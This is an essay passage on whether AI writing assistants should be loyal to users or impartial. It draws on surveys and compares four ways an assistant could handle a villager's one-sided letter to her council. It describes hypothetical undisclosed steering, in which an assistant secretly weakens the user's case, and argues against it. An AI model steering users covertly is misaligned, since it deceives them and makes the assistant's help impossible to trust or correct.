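The limited evidence doesn't show that people want a loyal assistant for themselves and an impartial one for everyone else. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people two lists of principles for AI models. They derived the first from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the second from those choices, people's reasons for them, and their general views on how AI should behave. Forty-one participants preferred the second list for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI used by the American population.

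Participants' reasons differed slightly between the two questions. When choosing for themselves, seven mentioned fairness and nine mentioned tone. When choosing for everyone, thirteen mentioned fairness and five mentioned tone. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. The survey also had no question about whether an assistant should take its user's side against someone else, where personal and public preferences seem most likely to conflict.

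People may also judge an assistant differently once they think about who designed it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 Americans about a runaway train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards a single miner. Each participant read one of four versions of the scenario.

| Who or what participants judged | Said diverting the train was permissible | Said it should happen |
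|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the difference between them in the last column was not statistically significant. They were stricter when the description mentioned the engineers, even when they were still judging the robot. The villager might similarly accept a one-sided letter from a friend or an assistant, but object if she learned that a company had designed its assistant to write such letters or to tone them down. These are extrapolations from a single story about killing.

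Chen and Xie describe another experiment that is closer to the dispute over the field. People were more likely to say that fairness should come before the greatest total benefit when an AI system, rather than a human, was sharing out scarce resources. This suggests that people might expect an assistant to divide up a timetable more even-handedly than a neighbour would, although the experiment didn't test favouritism.

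### Four ways to write the letter

The objections apply differently to four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the assistant does with the villager's request |
|---|---|
| Full loyalty | Includes the accusation and doesn't mention the estate's children |
| Loyalty with a floor | Tells her it won't accuse the teenagers without evidence, then makes her strongest honest case |
| Disclosed prompts | Asks whether she wants to address where the children will play, explains why it is asking, and lets her turn such questions off |
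| Undisclosed steering | Weakens her case or plays up the estate's needs without telling her |

**Full loyalty** avoids paternalism completely but leaves the teenagers exposed to a false accusation. A defender could say the council should check residents' claims, and that the law already deals with serious lies about people. But the council may not have time to check hundreds of letters, and a legal remedy usually comes after the damage. Full loyalty may not even serve the villager if she also believes in fair dealing.

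**Loyalty with a floor** isn't paternalistic, because it protects the teenagers for their own sake rather than the villager's. The villager knows which sentence the assistant refused to write and can add it herself. Someone still has to decide where to set the floor, and the assistant could misjudge a case. For instance, the villager might have a photograph of the damage being done, so the assistant should ask about evidence before refusing.

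A minimum standard that only rules out false accusations would still let the letter ignore the children. A company could also require every letter to describe the other side's needs, but then the villager's advocate would be arguing for her opponents too. Mill's distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it counts against this requirement, at least while the estate's families can speak for themselves. The case for it would be stronger if the council heard only from the village.

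Disclosed prompts give the user a fact and leave the decision to her, so they don't interfere with her liberty. They may even help her, since the council is likely to ask where the children will play. The partialist's best objection is that constant reminders imply loyalty is a failing. Letting users turn the reminders off largely answers this objection, but the people who care least about outsiders will probably turn them off first.

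Prompts would therefore mostly reach people who care about outsiders but haven't noticed the harm. That could still be worthwhile, since in Aaldering and colleagues' experiments, people who cared about outsiders were the ones who held back when helping their own team hurt the other. Whether the prompts are on by default also matters, because people tend to keep default settings. A company can combine prompts with a floor, as long as turning off the prompts doesn't remove the floor.

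Steering the villager without telling her is clearly paternalistic if it is for her own good. If it is for the estate's good, it isn't paternalistic, but it still deceives her. The need to protect the teenagers doesn't justify the deception, because an open refusal protects them just as well. Hidden steering would achieve more than an open refusal mainly by weakening demands she is entitled to make, which is where the case for interfering is weakest.

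Hidden steering is also harder to correct. Well-meant influence can backfire, as a few treatments did in the megastudy of political hatred. A villager who doesn't know that her assistant is steering her can't complain that it has misunderstood the estate, or that it has conceded the one morning her neighbours need. If she found out later, she would have reason to doubt every letter it had written for her.
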